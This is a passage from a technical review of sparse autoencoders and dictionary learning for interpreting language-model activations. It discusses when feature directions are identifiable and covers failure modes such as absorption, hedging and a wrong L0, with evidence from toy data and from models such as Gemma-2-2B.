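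On real models, the evidence for stronger encoders is mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B's activations to classify texts. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA codes, 94.6% with codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The increase was 0.100 for TopK and 0.132 after 16 rounds of refining the code, but only 0.041 for matching pursuit. Since matching pursuit can improve reconstruction through chance overlaps, its lower loss doesn't show that it found the right features.

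There are also reasons to keep the encoder weak. O'Neill and colleagues say that people prefer simple encoders because they worry that stronger ones could extract features the model does not use. The next layer of a language model also begins with a linear map, so it may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate optimisation can find. O'Neill and colleagues consider this view too restrictive, since activations result from many rounds of computation. Vompa adds that transformers, the type of network behind language models, could in principle run iterative sparse decoding across several layers. If trained models do this, they could use features that no one-layer encoder can read, but Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

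## When the data determine unknown feature directions

Interpretability researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they must infer both the directions and the codes from the activations. If each column of A is an activation and the matching column of X is its code, then A = WX, where the columns of W are the directions. The researchers know only A. *Dictionary learning* is the study of this problem. The directions are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the directions.

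### Perfect reconstructions that disagree

For any invertible n × n matrix M, WX = (WM)(M⁻¹X), so the dictionary WM reproduces every activation exactly, even though it may mix all the features together. A linear autoencoder trained only on reconstruction therefore finds the right subspace but not the directions within it, as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out. Sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary, because most mixtures turn a code with a few active features into one with many.

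Reordering or rescaling the features leaves a code just as sparse. Reordering loses nothing because the order has no meaning. Doubling a direction and halving its strengths gives the same data, so researchers can compare a feature's strength across samples but not with another feature's strength. A negative scale would reverse a direction, but nonnegative codes rule this out.

Merging and splitting do more damage. A latent that merges "dog" with "animal" loses the distinction between them. If an autoencoder splits "dog" into one latent for news and another for fiction, a monitor built on the news latent will miss dogs in fiction. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can split a feature this way and still score well on the usual evaluations.

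More data does not always settle which explanation is right. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give an example in which an activation takes the values u and v equally often. In one explanation, two equally common concepts each produce a different value. In another, concept A is present 75% of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept B is present the other 25% of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but when v appears, the concept is certain under the first and equally likely to be A or B under the second.

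### Two features that always fire together

The same problem can arise without any randomness. Take two planted features with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), which always fire together with strengths in the ratio 3 to 4. Every activation is then

3t·w₁ + 4t·w₂ = (3t, 4t) = 5t·(0.6, 0.8)

for some t, so all samples lie on one ray. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5t explains them equally well. So does the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) with strengths 3.75t and 1.75t, along with infinitely many other pairs. A method that sees only activations receives the same input in every case, and therefore can't tell which features the experimenter planted.

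A sparse method will choose the single feature, because that requires one active latent instead of two. The feature's direction has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the two planted directions. An experimenter who requires a cosine of 0.9 to count a feature as recovered would record two failures, although no method could have done better.

If the ratio between the two features' strengths varies, the samples determine the plane containing the feature directions, but may not determine the directions themselves. For example, if the second strength ranges from half to twice the first, the samples fill a wedge between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Any two directions in the plane that enclose this wedge, including its edges, can reproduce the samples with nonnegative strengths. To separate the features, a researcher needs other evidence, such as text in which one appears without the other, or an experiment that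 pushes the network's activations along each direction and compares the effects.

### Sparse codes with enough variety

Features are easier to separate when each one occurs in many combinations. Samples that contain only "dog" and "park" lie in one plane, and samples that contain only "dog" and "vet" lie in another. These planes meet in a line along the direction of "dog". Any dictionary that reproduces all such samples using two active features per sample must contain the same planes, and therefore the same lines. Two features that always occur together give only one plane, so there is no intersection to identify either direction.

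Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a version of this idea for any k in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that the spark of the true dictionary is above 2k, so no two codes with k active features give the same activation. If the data contain k + 1 samples with random strengths for every combination of k features, then the dictionary and the codes are unique up to order and scale. An earlier theorem needed as many samples but placed more conditions on any other dictionary that fits the data and on its codes. Hillar and Sommer require only that the other dictionary use at most k features per sample.

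With 16 features and 3 active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. The toy data of Korznikov and colleagues has 3,200 features with 20 active, for which the theorem requires about 10⁵³ samples. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of those features from vastly fewer, so the requirement is far stricter than necessary.

The theorem also provides no way to find the dictionary. It guarantees that any method that reconstructs all the data perfectly with k active features has found the right dictionary, but the search is NP-hard in general. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and drew 50,000 samples. By the random-sampling version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, that is enough to determine a unique answer with a probability of about 95%. A TopK autoencoder's directions had an average cosine of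 0.97 with the planted ones under one-to-one matching. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 0.63, which by a rough calculation is no better than 16 random directions. It may have failed partly because half of the planted strengths were negative, and ReLU latents cannot be negative.

### Random codes and efficient algorithms

If features turn on independently at random, far fewer samples are enough. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) look for the dictionary whose codes have the smallest total L1 norm. They assume low coherence, normally distributed strengths, and the same number n of features and dimensions. About n log n samples then typically make the true dictionary a *local minimum*, meaning that no small change to it lowers the norm. A search that starts elsewhere may still end at a different local minimum.

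*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an algorithm that provably recovers the feature directions. It also assumes n = d, but the directions need only be linearly independent. The algorithm considers one feature across all samples instead of one sample at a time. If two features each fire on 5% of samples, a mixture of their values is nonzero on almost 10%. The true features are therefore the weighted sums of an activation's entries that are nonzero on the fewest samples.

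Minimizing the number of nonzero readings is a hard search problem, so Spielman and colleagues minimize the sum of the readings' absolute values instead. To exclude the useless solution in which every reading is zero, they require the reading on one chosen sample to equal 1. This favours whichever feature is strongest on that sample. Each choice gives a linear program, which standard software can solve. Repeating the procedure with many samples, or with sums of two samples, recovers all the features when up to about √n are active at once. Spielman and colleagues prove that algorithms of this kind fail somewhat above that level.

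The table compares the requirements. For the example sizes, all unknown constants are set to one.

| Result | Directions | Codes | Samples | Example: n = 100, k = 5 | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | spark above 2k; n may exceed d | every combination of k features | (k + 1) × number of combinations | 450 million | no |
| Gribonval and Schnass | n = d, low coherence | independent, normal strengths | n log n | 460 | no, only a local minimum |
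| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | n = d | independent, symmetric strengths | n log n | 460 | no |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | n = d | as above, with k up to about √n | n² log² n | 210,000 | yes |

The last three results offer these savings only without superposition, which limits their use for interpretability. The algorithm depends on readings that each respond to only one feature, and features in superposition can't all have such readings.

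### Features that rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove an identifiability theorem that allows superposition and does not require the number of features to be known. It builds on a line of work that includes 2014 algorithms by Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra for incoherent dictionaries with more features than dimensions. Chen and colleagues do not assume random codes. Their conditions, which describe what happens as n grows, are:

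- The number of active features per sample, k, stays bounded.
- When a feature is active, its average strength does not shrink towards zero. (Every code is first scaled to length one.)
- Strengths are never negative.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular, with a coherence that approaches zero.
- For any two features i and j, the share of i's samples on which j is also active is far below 1/√n.

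Under these conditions, any two explanations of the same data have nearly the same directions. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as n grows, but the theorem does not give its size for any particular n.

The last condition comes from averaging all the activations on which feature i is active. This average contains wᵢ at roughly its typical strength, plus a little of every feature that was sometimes active at the same time. If each of the other features appears on at most a share ρ of these samples, its direction enters the average with a weight of at most ρ. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of the other features' combined contribution is at most about nρ². This contribution is negligible if ρ is far below 1/√n, and the average then points along wᵢ. A researcher can't compute the average without knowing when feature i is active, so it serves only to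 prove that a rival explanation must contain the same direction.

The condition looks stricter than necessary for the proof. At most k − 1 other features are active on any sample, so their shares add up to at most k − 1, which bounds the squared contamination by (k − 1)ρ. If k is bounded, it is enough for ρ to approach zero at any rate. For 256 features with 3 active and ρ = 1/√n = 1/16, the first bound is 1 and this one is 1/8.

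Even the weaker form of the condition excludes a lot. A "dog" feature that never fires without "animal" has a share of 100%. Independent features can also violate the condition, because the share then equals the other feature's firing rate. In SynthSAEBench-16k, some features fire on 40% of samples, while the threshold, 1/√n, is 0.8%. The equal-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues come closer to meeting the condition, with firing rates of 0.6% and a threshold of 1.8%.

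The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only among explanations that meet all its conditions. In the always-together example, the explanation with a single merged feature meets the co-occurrence condition, while the one with two planted features violates it. The merged direction is therefore the identifiable "feature", even though the experimenter planted two. For language models, the theorem would establish that there is only one explanation with rarely co-occurring features, but not whether the model's own features rarely co-occur.

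The conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem prevent a rival explanation from splitting one feature into several, although the theorem's wording allows it. Both explanations must meet the same conditions, so the argument also works with their roles exchanged, and neither can have more features than the other. Researchers do see such splitting in practice, where several latents often have similar directions.

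### A test with 256 features

To test the co-occurrence condition, Chen and colleagues planted 256 features in 48 dimensions, with 3 active per sample, and trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents. Their training method, *bias adaptation*, adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires on a chosen share of samples, which they set to 1%. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.946 or more with it. The recovery rate fell sharply as the largest co-occurrence share approached 1/√256, or 6.25%.

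The drop is clear evidence that co-occurrence can make this method fail. It is weaker evidence for the formula 1/√n, because the test used only one value of n, and a fixed limit of about 6% would have produced the same curve. It also doesn't show that the data stopped determining the directions at that point, since the tighter bound on contamination is still small there. The test was demanding in one respect, because the closest pair of features was far from perpendicular. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the cosine of a third of the smallest angle between two features, so a threshold of 0.946 implies that this pair had a cosine of about 0.55.

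### What the training proof simplifies

Identifiability means that the data contain a right answer, and Chen and colleagues also prove that a version of their training method finds it. After a bounded number of steps, every feature has at least one latent whose direction matches it almost exactly. For this proof, they also assume that the feature directions are random, all features fire about equally often, the biases are fixed, and a smooth function replaces the ReLU.

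In simulations with 384 features in 100 dimensions, the equal-frequency assumption affected recovery, which dropped significantly when half of the features fired less than 0.3 times as often as the rest. Dividing the latents into groups with different target firing rates recovered many of the rare features.

The most important simplification is to shrink the autoencoder's output almost to zero. Each latent then trains as if the others did not exist, which makes the mathematics manageable but removes the competition between latents. In ordinary training, once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the remaining error pushes other latents towards something else. Without this effect, a latent finds a feature only if it happens to start close to it, so the proof needs an enormous number of latents:

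m ≥ n × (1/p)ᵏ

Here p is the share of samples on which each latent fires, and all active features have equal strength. For the sizes in the co-occurrence test, the formula gives 256 × 100³, or 256 million latents, but the autoencoders in that test had 2,048. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave a proof with competing latents to future work.

The guarantee would also be of limited use with so many latents. It covers at least one correct latent for each of the 256 features, but the others may be incorrect. In a language model, where the features are unknown, a researcher would have no way to tell which latents are correct.

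### Encoding a code and getting it back

Song and colleagues offer a different argument, specific to TopK autoencoders. It relies on the *round-trip property*, which means that decoding any code with at most k active features and then encoding the resulting activation returns the original code. They prove that the decoder's spark must then be above 2k. Otherwise, two different codes would give the same activation, and the encoder, which returns only one code per activation, would get at least one of them wrong. Combined with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this would mean that two TopK autoencoders that perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data must have learned the same directions.

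O'Neill and colleagues argue that one-layer encoders can't recover every code when features are in superposition. By the same argument, when k is 2 or more, a TopK autoencoder with more latents than dimensions never has the round-trip property exactly.

Song and colleagues derive the property from two conditions on the trained autoencoder, so those conditions can't both hold in superposition either. The first is zero reconstruction error. The second is that every possible code with k active latents occurs somewhere in the training data. No finite dataset can satisfy the second condition, and they acknowledge that real data can only approximate it. An approximate version of the argument might still explain why separately trained TopK autoencoders tend to learn similar features, but nobody has proved one.

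### The same dictionary on every run

Researchers can't compare a language model's dictionary with the truth, but they can train several autoencoders from different random starting points and compare the results. Song and colleagues argue that this agreement should be a standard measure of quality. They match the latents of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosines. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same score, except that they keep the sign. Both teams also measured agreement with the planted directions in toy data:

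| Autoencoders | Features | Latents | Agreement between runs | Agreement with planted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Song and colleagues, TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues, TopK | 100 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, ordered | 100 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In the first row, the autoencoders found the planted directions but disagreed with each other. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the spare latents, since several of them can match one feature well. The scoring adds to the difference because only the best 80 latents count towards agreement with the planted directions, while all 160 count towards agreement between runs.

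The moderate scores in the second row are weaker evidence of success than they look, because random directions also score fairly high in data with only 20 dimensions. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.5 between runs and 0.67 against the planted features.

In the third row, the autoencoders resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, the opposite of the first row. Separate runs can make the same mistake, just as dictionaries of different widths can. In the always-together example, every run could find the direction (0.6, 0.8), which matches neither planted feature.

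Ambiguous data are probably not the main reason for the errors in the third row. The *ordered* autoencoder in the fourth row, which is also trained to rank its latents by importance, recovered the planted features more accurately from the same data and had a much lower reconstruction error (0.007 compared with 0.026). The ordinary autoencoders had therefore not found the best available solution.

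In Song and colleagues' experiments, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery and stayed below it, so they treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. That bound fails for Wang and colleagues' ordinary autoencoders, which scored 0.57 for agreement between runs and 0.48 for recovery of the planted directions. Poor recovery can't be inferred from low agreement either, since the autoencoders with 160 latents recovered the planted features almost perfectly despite low agreement between runs.

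## Which features the training loss prefers

A sparse autoencoder can miss the true features even when the data determine them, because a wrong dictionary sometimes has a lower training loss than the true one. When researchers plant the features themselves, they can calculate both losses and see which term in the loss causes the difference.

### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength 2, and a latent already points in exactly the right direction. If the latent fires with strength x and the L1 penalty has weight λ = 1, the loss is

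(2 − x)² + |x|

The loss is lowest at x = 1.5, where it is 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct value, x = 2. In general, the penalty lowers a strength s to s − λ/2 and sets any feature weaker than λ/2 to zero. The code is therefore wrong even though the direction is right, and weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

Bal's toy autoencoder with an L1 penalty had this bias. The calculation doesn't depend on where the activations come from, so it applies equally to L1 autoencoders for language models. Newer designs are meant to avoid the problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK drops the penalty, and that gated autoencoders decide whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

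### Absorption

In a simple example, every sample contains a parent feature p, such as "animal", and 20% also contain a child feature c, such as "dog". Both features have strength 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular. The true dictionary {p, c} reconstructs every sample perfectly. So does {p, p + c}, provided that its first latent is inactive whenever c is present.

| | True dictionary {p, c} | Absorbing dictionary {p, p + c} |
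|---|---|---|
| Parent only (80% of samples) | p fires at 1 | p fires at 1 |
| Parent and child (20%) | p and c both fire at 1 | only p + c fires, at 1.41 |
| Mean L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean L1 cost | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The second latent fires at √2 ≈ 1.41 because its direction, like all the others, has length one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower for the wrong dictionary.

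Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption* and prove that one dictionary can change gradually into the other without the loss rising. They give the encoder the rows p − δc and c, and the decoder the columns p and c + δp. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ, so each small step towards full absorption lowers the penalty.

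They then trained an L1 autoencoder on four planted features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) could fire only with another (the parent), the parent's latent kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. If the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent's latent still fired alongside the child, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

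Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because it is easy to check which words start with S even though the model's "starts with S" direction is unknown. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A different latent fired on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main latent does when it fires.

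Switching off the autoencoder's latent for "short" harmed the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the latent. So the model was using first-letter information that the autoencoder had merged into this latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. A safety monitor that relied on a latent affected by absorption would miss the behaviour in seemingly arbitrary situations, even though the latent's typical examples all look right.

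### Composed features

Features can also merge without a hierarchy. Suppose every sample shows one of two shapes and one of two colours. If the shape and colour always have the same strength, using a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", gives a sparsity penalty of √2 per unit of strength, while using separate latents gives 2. Merging them is hardly a mistake, though, because nothing in such data shows that shape and colour are separate features.

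A fairer test lets the two strengths vary independently between 0 and 1. The two shapes lie at opposite ends of a horizontal axis and the two colours at opposite ends of a vertical one, so the activations fill a square. When the true directions reconstruct a point with strengths x and y, the L1 penalty is x + y, which averages 1. Four diagonal directions also reconstruct every point, with a penalty of √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94. The penalty therefore favours the diagonals, even though independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, would find the true axes from the same data.

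The diagonals lose this advantage once more than about 22% of samples contain only a shape or only a colour. In small experiments where 75% of samples contained only one of the two, autoencoders still sometimes learned diagonals. The true features would have given a lower loss in those runs, but training failed to reach them.

The evidence from language models is limited. Chanin and colleagues mention in their paper on absorption that another team trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first. The second autoencoder split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The latent's direction is therefore close to a sum of other directions, but the model may also have a separate feature for Einstein.

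### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The sparsity penalty causes absorption and composition. Reconstruction error causes a different problem when a dictionary has too few latents: it favors latents that mix features. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of samples and with the child on 10%, and the autoencoder has a single latent. If that latent points along the parent, it misses the child and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, because capturing part of the child more than makes up for reconstructing lone parents slightly worse.

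Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this *hedging* and show that it doesn't require a hierarchy. If two features are positively correlated, the latent for one picks up a positive component of the other, although a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If they are negatively correlated, the component is negative, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. When the features were independent, the latent learned the right direction.

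To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the missing feature's component once a new latent represents that feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, this *hedging degree* was highest in narrow dictionaries and stayed above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536.

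The measure falls with width partly because it averages over all the old latents, and 64 new ones can affect only a small fraction of 65,536. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because ordinary training noise probably moves latents along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents tend to lie in those directions too. The result fits the toy prediction, but the values for wide dictionaries are weak evidence of hedging.

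Widening a dictionary worsens absorption and narrowing it worsens hedging, so changing the width can't fix both. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries increase hedging.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, work through a case with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of samples, both occur together on another 40%, and the rest are empty. Only one latent may fire per sample. The true dictionary then misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Changing the first latent's direction to 0.6 of the first feature plus 0.4 of the second lowers the error to 0.154. The absorbing dictionary would lower it to zero.

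In a larger test, they planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and below the true L0 such a plot would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

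Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss if some samples have more active features than the number of latents allowed to fire. In a small experiment, they started training at the true dictionary with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and the latents moved away from it. The proof only partly matches the experiments. It implies that adding some of any sometimes-omitted feature to a latent lowers the loss, even if the feature is independent, but the trained autoencoders mixed only correlated features and added negative components for negatively correlated ones. The proof leaves out the offset that real autoencoders learn. This offset can account for the average contribution of missing features, so that mixing lowers the loss only through the correlated part.

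Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many latents remained correct, and lowering L0 to the right value during training corrected the rest. Autoencoders that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

The true L0 is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more similar. In the toy data, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that could use only a few latents also did best at about that L0. Most public autoencoders they checked have an L0 below 100.

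This agreement suggests that very sparse dictionaries mix features, but it doesn't establish 200 as the correct L0. For one Gemma layer, the average cosine was lowest at a higher L0, in a long flat stretch of the curve. In the first-letter tests on a different set of Gemma autoencoders, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 between 25 and 100. The best L0 also depends on how many latents the autoencoder has, so it isn't an estimate of k, the number of features active in the model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent.

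### When the true dictionary is optimal

The examples so far compare one dictionary with another, while Cui and colleagues try to find the best of all possible dictionaries. Their autoencoder has no bias and no L1 penalty, and its encoder projects inputs onto the decoder directions. They report that the true directions are optimal when overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

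Even with the true directions, the codes can be wrong. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. The code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) comes back as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. No method could do better from the activation alone, because both codes produce the same activation. In another example, with three directions 120 degrees apart like the colour directions in the plane, the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) comes back as (0.3, 0, 0). The encoder adds its own error here, since it would return (0.3, 0, 0) even if the true code were (0.4, 0.2, 0), a sparser code with the same activation. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that neither exact reconstruction nor the correct dictionary guarantees the correct code.

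The true directions are not optimal for every polygon. In a plane, four latents pointing right, left, up and down reconstruct every activation perfectly with a ReLU encoder, whereas the three colour directions reconstruct most mixtures imperfectly. Without a penalty or a limit on active latents, the loss is therefore lower for four arbitrary directions than for the three true ones. The same construction works in any space if the autoencoder has at least twice as many latents as the space has dimensions, as autoencoders for language models usually do.

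Cui and colleagues also prove that the true dictionary is optimal, and the codes correct, when features are extremely sparse. In the limit of extreme sparsity, no sample contains more than one active feature. With 200 features, even an average of 0.1 active features per sample would mean that each feature is absent from 99.95% of samples. The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions can meet this condition in d dimensions, but the Gemma dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues have 32 latents per dimension.

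For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss that gives less weight to errors in activation dimensions that mix many features, using low variance as a sign of mixing. On toy data with low sparsity, this brought the codes closer to the planted ones. On Pythia-160M, it added an average of 3.8 percentage points to a score for how well verbal descriptions predict when latents fire. That score measures how easy the latents are to describe, not whether they recover the true features. Reweighting can't help when a wrong dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, because an error of zero stays zero under any weights.

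### Ties and traps

Such ties in loss between right and wrong dictionaries are central to *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025). The researchers planted four directions and found an autoencoder that had almost no loss even though its directions matched none of them. For example, if the planted directions are two opposite pairs that form a cross in a plane, a rotated copy of the cross reconstructs every activation equally well.

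Their theory also describes how training can get stuck. When the set of latents that fire for each feature is fixed, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder. The loss is therefore *biconvex*, but it isn't convex in both together, so training can reach a point where changing either one alone doesn't lower it.

For example, an autoencoder might have two latents for two perpendicular features. The first latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never fires. The total error is 1, although two correct latents would bring it to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that such *partial minima* exist for a wide range of patterns in which one latent responds to several features. One remedy is to restart dead latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the loss,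 as the theory predicts, but that doesn't show that the new latents are correct.

The theory treats each feature as if it occurred alone. Tang and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by C(n(1 − S))², where C is the largest reconstruction error on any sample and n(1 − S) is roughly the average number of active features. With an average of 0.1 active features, the bound is 1% of C. But their benchmark has about 10 active features per sample, which makes the bound 100 times C and so useless. The traps may well exist in denser data too, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

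Tang and colleagues also propose *feature anchoring*, which adds a penalty that ties some latents to directions already known to be correct. On their benchmark, anchoring raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of the unanchored features from 84.9% to 87.6%. Researchers would need some trustworthy directions before they could use the method on a language model.

### One feature at a time

A short calculation connects several of these failures. Let r be the part of an activation that the other latents leave unexplained, and let v be the direction of one more latent. Its best strength is v·r − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, and firing at this strength lowers the loss by

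(v·r − λ/2)²

The best v maximizes the average of this quantity over all samples. If almost every sample on which the latent would fire contains just one unexplained feature, the best v is that feature's direction. If a second feature is often present too, tilting v towards it usually lowers the loss further, which is how hedging arises.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) analyses how much of what the latents leave unexplained exceeds the sparsity threshold. It finds that the loss can favour merging and splitting features, even with unlimited data and perfect training. Absorption and differences between training runs arise because training selects latents in sequence, and each one changes what remains for the others to explain. Sparse reconstruction recovers the true features only under structured conditions, such as when one feature dominates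 the samples on which a latent fires.

### From toy failures to real ones

These failures are a strong argument for toy models. *Feature Hedging* and *Sparse but Wrong* used planted features to work out how autoencoders would go wrong, then found matching signs in language models. Other researchers had already noticed that autoencoders with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks, and the toy model provided an explanation. Absorption may have been found in language models first, since Chanin and colleagues compare the toy result to a pattern they "saw in real SAEs". They isolated the cause in the toy model by making one feature depend on another and changing nothing else, after which absorption appeared. Nobody can run that experiment on a language model, because its features are unknown.

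As with matching pursuit, knowing the mechanism gives us more reason to expect these failures in language models. Absorption needs only a parent feature, a child feature that never occurs without it, and pressure towards sparsity. Language contains such pairs. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. The calculation is also the same in 2 dimensions as in 2,304.

Toy models provide much less evidence about how large the effects are. The harm absorption does depends on how often a child feature occurs with its parent, and the experimenter chose that frequency. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is a main reason why sparse autoencoders do worse than supervised probes on language models. Their measurements support the mechanism but don't show how much of the difference in performance it explains.

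## Sparsity, overlap and co-occurrence in language model activations

The harm that absorption and hedging do in a language model depends on how often its features fire and which of them fire together. The recovery theorems depend on the same quantities and on the angles between feature directions. Nobody can measure any of these directly, so researchers measure an autoencoder's latents instead, and the autoencoder's mistakes carry over into the measurements.

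The table compares what the theorems require with what two toy datasets contain. The co-occurrence share in the last row is the fraction of samples activating one feature that also activate another.

| | Strictest theorem | Most lenient theorem | Data of Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per sample | a small fixed number | about 380, for 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions | about 20 | about 34 |
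| Firing rates | roughly equal | high compared with those of the features that have no latent | equal, or from 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000 | 0.05% to 40% |
| Directions | nearly perpendicular | no 2k of them linearly dependent | random | random, pushed slightly apart |
| Largest co-occurrence share | far below 1/√n | any fixed level below 100% | the highest firing rate | 100% |

### How many features are active

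The usual reason to expect sparsity is an observation about the world. Klindt and colleagues call the variables behind an image "likely sparse" because any one image shows only a few of all possible objects. An autoencoder's L0, the average number of latents active per input, can't confirm that features are sparse, since researchers choose it. The reconstruction error could be more informative. If the autoencoder had the true feature directions, the error would fall as more latents were allowed to be active, then stay near zero once their number reached the number of active features.

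*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the residual errors of autoencoders with 32, 64 and 128 active latents on text from an image-caption dataset. For Gemma 3 1B, the error fell from 0.277 to 0.234 to 0.201, or about 15% with each doubling. The paper cites these small errors as support for sparsity, and they do show that a few dozen directions approximate an activation fairly well. But the three values show no bend that would mark the true number of active features, and there could still be one beyond 128.

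Active features are also hard to count because they differ in strength. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found about 21 active latents per well-reconstructed activation. The strongest accounted for about 49% of the latents' total activation norm and the second for about 10%, which leaves roughly 2% on average for each of the others. Such an activation could be counted as having 2 active features or 21, depending on the threshold used to separate weak features from noise.

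Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 by measuring the overlap between decoder directions, which was smallest at the true L0 in toy data. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was smallest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK autoencoders and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. They suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single setting is correct.

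All these values are below 380, the level at which basis pursuit would start to fail with random directions. Even above that limit, the strongest features might still be readable.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Some latents are not sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether training creates such latents by mistake, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma-2-2B's last layer and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared.

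Chen and colleagues found related evidence in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their training method assigns target firing rates to groups of latents, and reconstruction got worse when the highest target was only 5%. So language model activations seem to contain something that is active much of the time.

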